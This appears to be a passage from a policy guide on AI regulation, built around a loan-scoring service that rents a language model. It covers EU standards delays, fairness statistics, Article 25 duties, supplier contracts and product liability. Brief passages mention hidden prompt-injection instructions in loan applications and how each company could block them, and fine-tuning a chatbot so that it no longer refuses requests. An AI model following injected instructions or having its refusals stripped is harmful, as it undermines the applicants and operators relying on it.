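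- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

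All three proposals would give the government a larger part in evaluating models. Schiff's bill would take the most control from developers, who could not release a model on their own judgement. It would also make the regulator's lack of expertise a bigger problem, because a slow or mistaken evaluation could hold up a harmless model.

### What a provider that builds on these models gains

The scoring firm gets some protection from dangers it could never test for itself. For instance, if its supplier secures the model properly, a thief is less likely to obtain a copy and study how to manipulate the scorer. The firm can also read the frameworks and model reports that California requires developers to publish, even if it operates only in Europe. In the EU, developers send Model Reports to the AI Office, and the Code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic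 risks.

Businesses that build on general-purpose models can also complain through a channel the AI Office has opened. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, they can use it if a developer's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity falls short.

The firm cannot tell from these rules whether the model assesses loans well. A model could pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still underrate people with several part-time jobs. If the Commission enforced the rules by taking the model off the EU market, the scorer would stop working, even though the firm had broken no rule.

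## How does a general principle become a duty that can be checked?

Most of the rules described so far require a provider to make its service fair, accurate or safe, but let the provider decide what those words mean for a particular product. Since nobody can inspect fairness directly, an inspector can instead count how many people a loan-scoring system approved from each of two groups, compare the result with a limit, and ask who signed the test report. A provider has to make several decisions to turn the word "fair" into a test report, and each decision narrows what it has promised.

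### From "fair" to a name on a report

The table follows one principle through the loan service.

| Link | In the loan service | What someone has to judge | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Treat applicants fairly | Which values matter | Nothing yet, but nobody can test it |
| Requirement | The scorer must not put an ethnic group at a disadvantage without good reason | Which groups to protect, and what counts as a good reason | Groups that nobody named; other senses of "fair", such as giving reasons |
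| Control | Retrain the scorer on more people with irregular income | Which cause of the gap to treat | Other causes, such as the bank's cut-off score |
| Measure | One group's approval rate divided by the other's | Which definition of fairness to use | Interest rates, loan sizes and people who never applied |
| Threshold | At least 0.8 | How large a gap is tolerable | Any difference between 0.8 and 1 |
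| Evidence | A test on 200 applicants from each group | How much data is enough | Applicants unlike those in the sample |
| Responsible person | The scoring firm's product manager, who can stop a release | Who has the power to correct a failure | The bank's part in the result |

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no test could cover every sense of fairness at once. But a firm can also start with the test and work backwards. If its testing software already calculates approval ratios, it may adopt the ratio as its measure and 0.8 as its limit, and only then write a requirement to match. Its report will look the same as one from a firm that began by asking whom the scorer might harm, so an inspector needs the reasons for each choice as well as the test result to tell the two apart.

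Written reasons also help people who disagree with the firm say exactly what they dispute. An applicant who complains that nobody explained a refusal is using "fair" in a sense that the firm left out when it wrote the requirement. A bank that considers the 0.8 threshold too lenient may accept everything else.

### Eighty approvals against sixty

Suppose the firm tests the scorer on 200 applicants from each of two ethnic groups. The scorer approves 80 (40 per cent) from the first group and 60 (30 per cent) from the second. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.75.

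The 1978 US federal guidance on hiring generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disadvantage that the employer may have to justify. The guidance does not cover loans, but its rule of thumb is a convenient threshold for this example. With a ratio of 0.75, the scorer appears not to meet it.

But the firm has tested only a sample, and another 400 applicants would have given a somewhat different ratio. A common way to estimate the uncertainty uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/80 − 1/200), or about 0.138. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back to a ratio gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.57 to 0.98. The whole interval lies below 1, so the scorer probably approves the second group less often. But the interval includes 0.8, so the firm cannot tell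 from this test whether the scorer breaks the rule.

If the approval rates stayed the same, the firm would need about 3,500 applicants in each group for the whole interval to fall below 0.8. If the bank receives 400 applications a year from the minority group, reaching that number would take almost nine years. Comparing the minority with all the bank's other applicants would shorten this to a little over five years, but the firm would probably have replaced the scorer by then.

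Someone therefore has to decide whether a firm passes when the interval contains 0.8. This scorer passes if a firm fails only when its whole interval lies below 0.8, but fails if the whole interval must lie above 0.8. Because a small sample gives a wide interval, the first rule rewards a firm for testing few people, while the second gives it a reason to test more.

If the test used the ratio without its interval, the result would depend heavily on chance. A scorer with a true ratio of 0.75 would reach 0.8 in about a third of tests of this size. A firm that tested that scorer three times on fresh samples and reported only the best result would pass about two times in three. An honest firm whose scorer had a true ratio of 0.85 would fail a single test about a third of the time.

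### Four definitions and the same 400 people

The approval ratio does not depend on who can repay. Suppose the firm somehow knows that 100 people in the first group and 75 in the second would repay a loan, perhaps because the second group earns less on average.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Would repay | 100 | 75 |
| Approved | 80 | 60 |
| Approved and would repay | 76 | 57 |
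| **Approval rate** | 40% | 30% |
| **Good payers whom the scorer approves** | 76% | 76% |
| **Approved applicants who repay** | 95% | 95% |
| **Good payers refused, per 100 applicants** | 12 | 9 |

The second group does worse on approval rate. Someone who would repay has the same chance of approval in either group, so the scorer is fair by the second definition. It is also fair by the third, since an approval means the same thing to the bank for both groups. The fourth definition, the measure of wrongful refusals used for the loan service so far, makes the first group look worse off.

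Improving one measure can worsen another. Raising the second group's approval rate to match the first's would mean approving 80 people in a group where only 75 would repay, so at least five would get a loan they could not afford. If two groups repay at different rates, a scorer that makes mistakes can't equalise every measure of this kind. In this example, the scorer approves 4 per cent of the people who would not repay in the first group and 2.4 per cent in the second.

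Collecting more data would not settle which definition to use, because the firm and a critic could accept every number in the table and still disagree. The firm might argue for the second definition because the bank's business is lending to people who repay. The critic could answer that the second group earns less partly because employers have discriminated against it, and that a scorer that is "fair" in this sense passes the disadvantage on. In practice, the firm could only estimate the repayment figures for refused applicants.

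### What 300 clean tests prove

Some failures are so rare that a test may not produce any. Suppose the firm tries 300 times to make the loan service reveal another applicant's payslip, and the service never does. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of 300 tries without a leak would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The firm can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower. If each of the bank's 50,000 applications gave the service one comparable chance to fail, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 500 leaks a year.

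If no test has failed, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If a test fails and the firm repairs the fault, it has changed the service and should start counting again.

Software can run 30,000 tests overnight, but the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what the service will meet in use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 30,000. For very rare failures, it may be better to directly check the control meant to prevent them. For example, the database itself might refuse any request for a file that doesn't belong to the officer's own applicant, whatever the language model does. An engineer can inspect that rule and try to get round it.

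### How Europe's standards fell behind

The EU AI Act does not specify which measure of fairness to use, how many applicants to test or what to do about a wide interval. Legislators expected harmonised standards to supply much of this detail. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the two bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then a second one in August 2025, which the Commission had set only that June.

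The European Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It later told the EU's Ombudsman that it had found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. By April, the standards bodies expected to finish in 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025).

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard could also skip its final vote if it did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and anyone can comment. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

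The draft on quality management then failed its enquiry, which closed in January 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reports that the draft received 1,288 comments. Too few national members voted in favour, and those that did represented too little of the population. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to deal with the remaining disputes. The two bodies adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology rules. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October.

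The other standards that the scoring firm needs are still in draft. The table combines ETUC's descriptions with a July list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by the Luxembourg government.

| Subject | Document | What it would give the scoring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 | Requirements for its policies, documentation and control of the scorer's life cycle |
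| Risk management | prEN 18228 | A process for finding, estimating and reducing risks to applicants |
| Data | prEN 18284 | Ways to measure whether data sets are representative, complete and correct |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Ways to assess and treat bias in the data and the model |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts by July | Requirements for records, instructions and the loan officers' controls |
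| Accuracy and robustness | A further part of prEN 18229 in February's plan | Terms and requirements for performance |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Specifications for protecting the scorer |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | A framework for checking the scorer against the Act |

The risk management standard will probably come too late for providers to prepare without rushing. DIN (2026), the German standards body, held its public enquiry on the draft from 11 September to 11 November. The quality management standard was adopted about five and a half months after its enquiry ended and took another three months to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, the Journal would cite the risk management standard in late July 2027, about four months before the high-risk duties begin. The target in the 2025 announcement was the end of 2026.

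### Why the work is hard

The committee, JTC 21, works by consensus among many people with different interests. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI quality consortium, describes heated arguments among hundreds of experts over working methods, who may take part and how to run the process. Elsewhere, Smith calls the committee one of the largest and most diverse in European standardisation in living memory. A more basic difficulty, according to Smith, is that standards normally record what good engineers already do, but the Commission wants standards in areas where no established practice exists.

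Europe could not simply use an existing standard either. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 would satisfy the Act's article on quality management and decided it would not, because it found that the two differed fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* gives an idea of the European meaning. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes managing risks to organisations themselves, such as the bank's lost profit from a wrongful refusal.

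Each draft also depends on others. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlines a June 2025 version of the data standard. Its section on poisoned data (data an attacker has corrupted) refers to the cybersecurity standard, and its section on removing bias refers to the bias standard. A late change to one draft can therefore require changes to several.

The Commission now tries to catch problems earlier by checking each standard it has requested before the public enquiry begins, and the committee limits the time for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). If the finished standards are still inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. It said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

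### What a presumption of conformity is worth

The quality management standard has a limited effect on the scoring firm, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standard covers, which are mainly those of Article 17 on quality management. An authority will assume that the firm has suitable procedures for testing its scorer, but has no reason to assume that the scorer passed a good test.

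That is still useful, because the firm does not have to defend its own system, perhaps to authorities in several countries who disagree about what is suitable. A small firm with one lawyer may value that certainty more than a large firm does.

A firm that bought EN 18286 in July 2026 and followed every clause had no presumption of conformity until the standard was cited in October. The label "EN" marks a European standard but doesn't guarantee that presumption. In early 2026 CEN and CENELEC were consulting on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC points out that nobody intends it to be harmonised under the Act. A bank could easily mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the one with legal effect.

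The Commission can also limit or end a presumption by restricting or withdrawing the citation of a standard, if a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard does not satisfy the law. Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority that finds that a compliant system still puts people's health, safety or rights at risk must require the provider to act.

### Who writes the standards

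National standards bodies appoint the experts who sit on JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers but do not vote or draft; there were seven in early 2026. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate this work and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent. This matters more for AI than for the dimensions of a plug. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* explains that the two private bodies must settle technical questions and also make discretionary choices about how to design and use high-risk AI so as to protect fundamental rights.

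The Commission replied that turning law into specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the standards' main users. It reviews each standard before citing it. Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses have seats and receive EU money. The consumer body ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. The small business body convenes the working group responsible for risk and quality management. The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

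That survey is limited evidence, since ETUC received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and cautions that they may not be representative. The "independents" category is also hard to rely on, because the complaint concerned consultants who do not disclose their clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so neither the public nor the Commission can check who those clients are. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, because a company can pay someone to attend every meeting, which a charity often cannot afford.

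The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested how. Her finding answers the charge that the Commission failed to supervise the process, but the objection that private bodies should not be making these choices is a matter for legislators, who gave them the task.

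Two of the drafts, however, leave the hardest choices to others. According to StandICT.eu, the risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but gives no acceptable levels. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the bias it covers as including bias that the provider and deployer do not want, according to their own specification of the system. If the scoring firm's specification tolerates a ratio of 0.75, it is unclear how far the bias standard would restrict this, though discrimination law still might. A complaint that standards writers decide what is fair may therefore be misdirected, because these drafts leave much of the decision to the firm that sells the scorer.

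This is also in tension with the Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards, which requires wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. A standard can meet the testing requirement without setting a pass mark, because two laboratories can both measure 0.75 even if they disagree about whether that is good enough. The requirement for clear wording is harder to reconcile with a limit that each provider sets for itself.

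### Turning legal text into tests and specifications

Researchers have tried to fill the gap without waiting for the committee. One attempt, *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov, Staab and colleagues, 2024), translates the Act's broad requirements into measurable ones for language models and tests them with existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The researchers ran these benchmarks on 12 well-known models and found shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks, particularly on robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

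Such a suite lets a scoring firm compare the models it might rent, and anyone can repeat the tests. But the suite tests models, whereas the Act's high-risk duties apply to systems with a particular use, such as scoring loan applicants from their bank statements. The 2024 scores are also of little use now because developers have since replaced the models.

Another approach comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out and documents what a system should do. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes combining two existing methods, PerSpecML and AMDiRE. PerSpecML is a guide to 60 concerns that arise in machine learning projects, grouped under the system's objectives, its users, its infrastructure, the model and the data. AMDiRE provides templates for three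 linked documents that record why a system is needed, what it must do and how it will do it.

One example is a platform that helps personnel departments screen job applications. The team meets personnel staff, data scientists, lawyers and regulators to list tasks and the concerns each task raises, such as bias in training the model. It then records each concern in the documents. The need for explanations, for instance, becomes an entry in the system specification: "Each model decision must be accompanied by a plain-language explanation." The documents also record who does what. A legal expert validates them, and the personnel department defines how to rank candidates.

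This covers the first and last links of the chain fairly well, and it lets an inspector trace a line in the specification back to the person who asked for it. It covers the middle links less well. That sentence lets an inspector check that every decision comes with an explanation, but not whether the explanation is true. Another entry only requires the platform to comply with the AI Act, which is the text that needed translating. None of the sample entries contains a threshold.

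The proposal is a short vision paper, and Villamizar and colleagues have not yet tested the combined method on a real project. They plan a software tool and say the work needs case studies with companies. They also cite a review in which Barletta and colleagues found no single framework that supports both technical and non-technical people through every phase of development. A firm that wants such a method today would have to assemble much of it itself.

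### "Appropriate" or 0.8

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, so the scoring firm has to guess what authorities will accept. It might spend €100,000 on tests no authority would have asked for, or €5,000 on tests an authority later rejects. Authorities in two countries could also reach opposite conclusions about the same scorer. A careless firm benefits from the vagueness because it can always claim it thought its level was appropriate. Lawmakers could avoid some of these difficulties by writing the numbers into the rules.

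A fixed number would end the guessing, but a firm can meet a number without treating anyone better. The scorer that approved 80 of 200 people in the first group and 60 of 200 in the second needs only four more approvals in the second group to reach a ratio of 0.8, and the firm could get them by granting four tiny overdrafts. It could instead attract 14 more applicants to the first group whom it would reject. That group's approval rate would fall to 80 in 214, lifting the ratio just above 0.8 although nobody has gained a loan. An authority applying the word "appropriate" could reject both tricks.

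Numerical requirements also go out of date, and the EU's compute threshold has the same problem. A limit on wrongful refusals that seems demanding in 2026 may be lax by 2028. Numerical requirements also suit some services better than others. China's pass marks apply to chatbots, which all face much the same test, but a single error limit for loan scoring, exam marking and border control would be too strict for one or too loose for another.

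Numbers would be easier to change in standards than in statutes, since no parliament has to vote. CEN and CENELEC have promised that when a standard skips its final vote, they will start work immediately after publication on a new version that deals with the comments. Even so, the first AI standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to reach the Official Journal.

The argument for fixed numbers is stronger for some steps than for others. A minimum sample size, a confidence level and a rule for whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass all depend on statistical methods, which change slowly and apply to loans and exams alike. A standard could fix these three and require each provider to choose its fairness measure and limit before testing, and to publish both choices with its reasons. The scoring firm could still choose a limit of 0.7, but its customers would see that number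 beside a rival's 0.9. The firm also could no longer pass by testing 200 people three times and reporting the best result.

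## Who is responsible when a service runs on another company's model?

The AI Act makes the scoring firm responsible for the accuracy, data and records of its loan scorer, but the scorer relies mostly on a language model that the firm rents. The firm cannot see the model's training data, repair the model or stop the developer from replacing it. The law addresses this partly by moving duties from one company to another and partly by making suppliers share information. The companies have to settle the rest by contract, and a small firm may have little say in the terms.

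### What the firm owes and what it controls

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists what a supplier might need to tell a provider for each of the Act's high-risk duties. The table applies that list to the loan service and adds who could act on the information.

| Duty | What the firm can find out itself | What it needs from the developer | Who can fix a problem |
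|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | How banks use the scorer | Risks found in the model; safeguards against them | Firm for the scorer; developer for the model |
| Data | Make-up of its own loan files | Make-up of the training data; results of bias checks | Developer by retraining; firm by fine-tuning, if its contract allows |
| Accuracy and security | Error rates of the finished scorer | Known weaknesses; what makes performance drop | Developer by patching the model; firm by limiting its use |
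| Records | The application it sent and the answer it got | Logs of the model's operation | Whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring after sale | Complaints and results from its ten banks | Coming updates; faults that other customers have reported | Developer, which decides when the model changes; firm, which can suspend the scorer |

The firm can measure most problems without help, because it can test the finished scorer, but finding the cause is harder. If a test shows that the scorer wrongly refuses too many applicants over 60, the firm cannot tell whether the training data or its own instructions to the model caused the errors. It can rewrite the instructions, or ask the bank to have a second officer read every refusal of someone over 60, but only the developer can fix a fault in the model.

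Updates leave the firm with even less control. If the developer replaces the model and the error rate rises from 0.4 to 1 per cent, the scorer will wrongly refuse 500 of the bank's applicants a year instead of 200. The firm is responsible for the result even though it did not choose the change and may not have known about it.

### How Article 25 moves the provider's duties

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which another company can take over the provider's role for a high-risk system:

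- It puts its own name or trademark on the system. The two companies can still agree in a contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) illustrates the second case with a retailer that buys software for ranking job applicants. Its personnel department then uses the software to decide on promotions, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the original assessment did not foresee these changes, the retailer probably becomes the provider. In the third case, a company becomes a provider by using a general chat service to build a tool that ranks CVs, even though it does not alter the chat service.

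The third rule is hard to apply when nobody builds a tool for the specific task. For example, a company might give all its staff a general assistant, and someone in personnel might ask it to compare three candidates' experience. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for counting as a provider would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk AI. With a high threshold, an employer could use a chatbot to rank candidates every day without anyone having a provider's duties.

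When the provider role moves, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendment, this help expressly includes adequate technical documentation, information on the system's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

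That exception gives suppliers an incentive to forbid high-risk uses in their terms and keep selling to banks. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification would make this harder. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, high-risk uses that a supplier promotes in its marketing are part of the system's intended purpose even if the terms of service ban them.

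### What the model developer has to hand over

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, including the type and origin of its training data. However, the developer writes one set of documents for all its customers, from toy makers to banks.

Article 25(4) is more useful to the scoring firm because it requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to meet its own duties. In March, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The final amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies in Article 25(4). The amended text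 published by Osborne Clarke also sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaking the cooperation rules. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

In Schnurr's reading, the supplier only has to provide information that the firm needs for a specific duty. The firm could ask how the model's accuracy varies with the language of a payslip, but it probably could not ask for a copy of the training data. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could show their most sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead of to the firm. The firm would then know that someone had checked the model's security, without learning how to break it. The Act does not yet explicitly provide for this.

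The firm may have no contract with the developer, because many firms rent models through a cloud platform that hosts models from several companies. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, observes that the Act barely addresses such platforms. Schnurr proposes that information should pass along the existing contracts, from developer to platform to scoring firm, and that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have obligations to the firm under Article 25(4).

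Under the proposal, the firm would not have to track down companies it has never dealt with, but it would have no claim against the developer, which knows most about the model. The Act does not clearly oblige the developer to answer the platform's questions either. The proposal suits large suppliers. CERRE's project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although Schnurr's paper describes the research as independent.

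### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model developer

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that fine-tunes a model takes on a model developer's duties only in exceptional cases, when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

A scoring firm will almost never come close to the threshold. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold of one third is 4 × 10^24. Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 loan files of 5,000 word fragments each would take about 3 × 10^20 operations by the same formula. The firm would have to do more than 13,000 times as much training to pass the threshold. If it does not know how much computing power the original took, it can use the fixed substitute thresholds that Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of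 2 August deadline* mentions.

Computing power is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have fine-tuned freely downloadable models on fairly small data sets and quickly changed what the models could do. This matters less for the loan scorer, because the firm must test and document the whole scorer however little training it did. The threshold leaves a larger gap for services that are not high-risk. A company could use very little computing power to fine-tune a chatbot so that it no longer refuses requests, and have none of a model developer's duties.

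Under Japan's guidelines, a provider that fine-tunes a model also counts as a developer, with no such threshold. Oh-Ebashi reports that version 1.2 defines training as determining or improving a model's parameters. The firm does not train the model by including five old loan decisions as examples in its instructions, or by looking up the bank's lending policy and adding it to each request, because neither changes the parameters.

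The guidelines also divide the work on interfaces, the connections through which one program uses another. Developers specify how the interface works, and providers write the software that uses it. If the specification asks for monthly income and the firm's software sends annual income, the mistake is the firm's, while an error in the specification itself is the developer's. The ministries also revised the two roles in document retrieval and in adjusting a model to human intentions. The guidelines are not binding, but a contract could adopt the same division.

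### What a contract can add

The law leaves much of the detail to the companies. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) recommends that contracts assign responsibility for matters such as documentation, testing, logs, model updates, audits and help with incidents. The table shows how some common terms would work for the scoring firm.

| Term | What the firm gains | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
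| Notice of changes | Time to test the new model | Thirty days' notice is too short if testing takes eight weeks |
| Fixed model version | The same model until an agreed date | The developer eventually retires the version |
| Test rights | A chance to examine the model before relying on it | Access may exclude the tests that matter |
| Logs | Evidence after a complaint | The developer may delete them before the complaint arrives |
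| Indemnity | The developer pays for certain claims against the firm | It may cover copyright claims but not bad scores |
| Liability cap | Little, if it limits what the developer owes | The firm's losses can exceed the cap |

Suppose the firm pays the developer $60,000 a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. An unannounced update raises wrongful refusals from 200 to 500 a year. The bank earns $500 on a typical loan, so it claims $150,000 for the extra 300 refusals. Even if the developer accepts the blame, the firm has to pay the other $90,000. The refused applicants receive nothing under the contract because they are not parties to it.

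Keeping the model at a fixed version probably protects the firm better than an indemnity, because it prevents the error instead of paying for part of the loss. It also gives the firm a stable system to assess under the AI Act. But freezing a model can also preserve its faults, so the contract should let the developer deliver urgent security fixes.

A small firm may not be able to get such terms. Schnurr notes that a provider using a model through an interface typically cannot access logs generated on the supplier's side. KIBV (2026), a German association of AI companies, urged legislators to stop companies from using contracts to push compliance duties onto smaller providers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an AI agent. These examples suggest that the larger company often sets the terms, but they do not show how often a small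 company that asks for better terms gets them.

The fines may give small firms some leverage, since a supplier covered by Article 25(4) now risks a penalty if it refuses all help. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms. A firm with one lawyer could send these to its supplier instead of drafting its own, though the supplier could still decline them.

### Dividing the controls among three companies

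The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides the work in more detail. Its framework of controls covers 18 subjects and distinguishes between the model provider, the provider of the platform that connects and runs models, and the application provider, which builds the service for end users. The scoring firm is an application provider. According to the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), application providers are accountable for controls within their own infrastructure and the products they develop.

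All three companies share responsibility for some controls. To deal with hidden instructions in a loan application, for example, the developer could train the model to resist them, the platform could block suspicious requests, and the scoring firm could delete the hidden text before it reaches the model. Each company should have an independent assessment, at least once a year, of the parts it is responsible for. When planning assessments, the application provider should concentrate on how it connects the parts of the service, what goes into and comes out of the model, and how it protects users.

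Three separate assessments can miss a fault in how the parts work together. If an updated model starts giving scores from 0 to 1 and the firm's software is built for scores from 0 to 100, the model, the platform and the software could each pass its own assessment while the service rejects everyone. Someone has to test the complete service after every change, and only the scoring firm has both a duty and a reason to do so.

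### Models with no supplier behind them

A firm can avoid some of these problems by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. Nobody can then change the model without the firm's knowledge. The firm can keep its own logs and run the same version for as long as it likes. But it has to find and repair faults itself, and it may have nobody to ask about the training data.

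The AI Act does not fully settle what the developer of such a model owes. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that models under free and open-source licences can be exempt from some duties. A developer loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, such as by charging for commercial use, or if the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools, but expressly not general-purpose models, from the duty to set out help in a written agreement. Read literally, the article requires a developer that has put a model online for anyone to download to reach a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses it. On Schnurr's narrower reading, the developer owes the firm nothing because they have no contract concerning the scorer.

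The firm should also check whether the model's licence excludes distribution in the EU. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded EU distribution. If it has, a firm that builds the model into a service and sells it there may have to take on those duties without the records needed to fulfil them.

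### Agents that use several companies' services

A written agreement is even less realistic when an agent chooses its suppliers as it works. Schnurr describes a financial adviser made up of four smaller agents that analyse data, study trades, carry them out and assess risks. Each may run on a different model, and the system may also consult a search engine. The search company may not know that its results are influencing a high-risk decision, so it is unlikely to have agreed to help with the paperwork.

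Combining services can also create faults that none of them has alone. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets its alarm threshold based on the first system's rating. If the first provider improves its ratings for elderly patients, within the limits of its original assessment, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither provider has necessarily made a substantial modification, so it is possible that neither has to reassess anything.

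The Commission's draft guidelines would stop providers from escaping the high-risk rules by splitting work across systems. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* reports that linked systems and agents are classified as high-risk if their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. But it is still unclear who is responsible when a general office agent starts ranking job applicants without being instructed to. Article 25 covers cases where a company has changed the system's purpose, and in this case no company has decided to change it.

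The Japanese ministries' advice to limit an agent's tools would also help. If the scoring firm let a loan agent contact only one credit bureau and one payment service, had contracts with both, and recorded every exchange, it could trace a mistaken payment to the one that supplied the wrong figure.

### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act's fines go to the state, so people harmed by an AI service need other laws to get compensation. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A service that changes every month could therefore soon fall under the new rules.

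The directive counts software and AI as products. An injured person must show that a defect caused them damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The law blog Inside Privacy lists psychological harm and property damage of any amount among the losses covered. Reed Smith explains that a company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. The liability cap in the developer's contract may still determine how the two companies divide the compensation costs.

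The new rules give little help to an applicant who is refused a loan. ActuIA points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable, even without fault, for harm to people but not for lost money. Under recital 24 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), discrimination does not by itself create liability either. A customer could have a claim if an agent deleted family photographs, but not if it paid €5,000 to the wrong person. The directive still allows claims under national law based on contract or fault, but the applicant usually has no contract with the scoring firm and would have to prove that the bank, the firm or the developer had been careless.

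The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made such proof easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so an applicant who suspects that a model update caused a refusal depends on national rules to obtain the developer's records.

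Even the product liability rules will not take effect everywhere at the same time, because each member state has to write them into its own law. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only Hungary had finished and that 13 states, including France and Spain, had made no significant progress. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company. The directive lets a court presume a defect or its link to the damage if, among other conditions, technical complexity makes the proof an "excessive" difficulty. The Swedish and Finnish drafts omit "excessive", which could make claims easier to win there.

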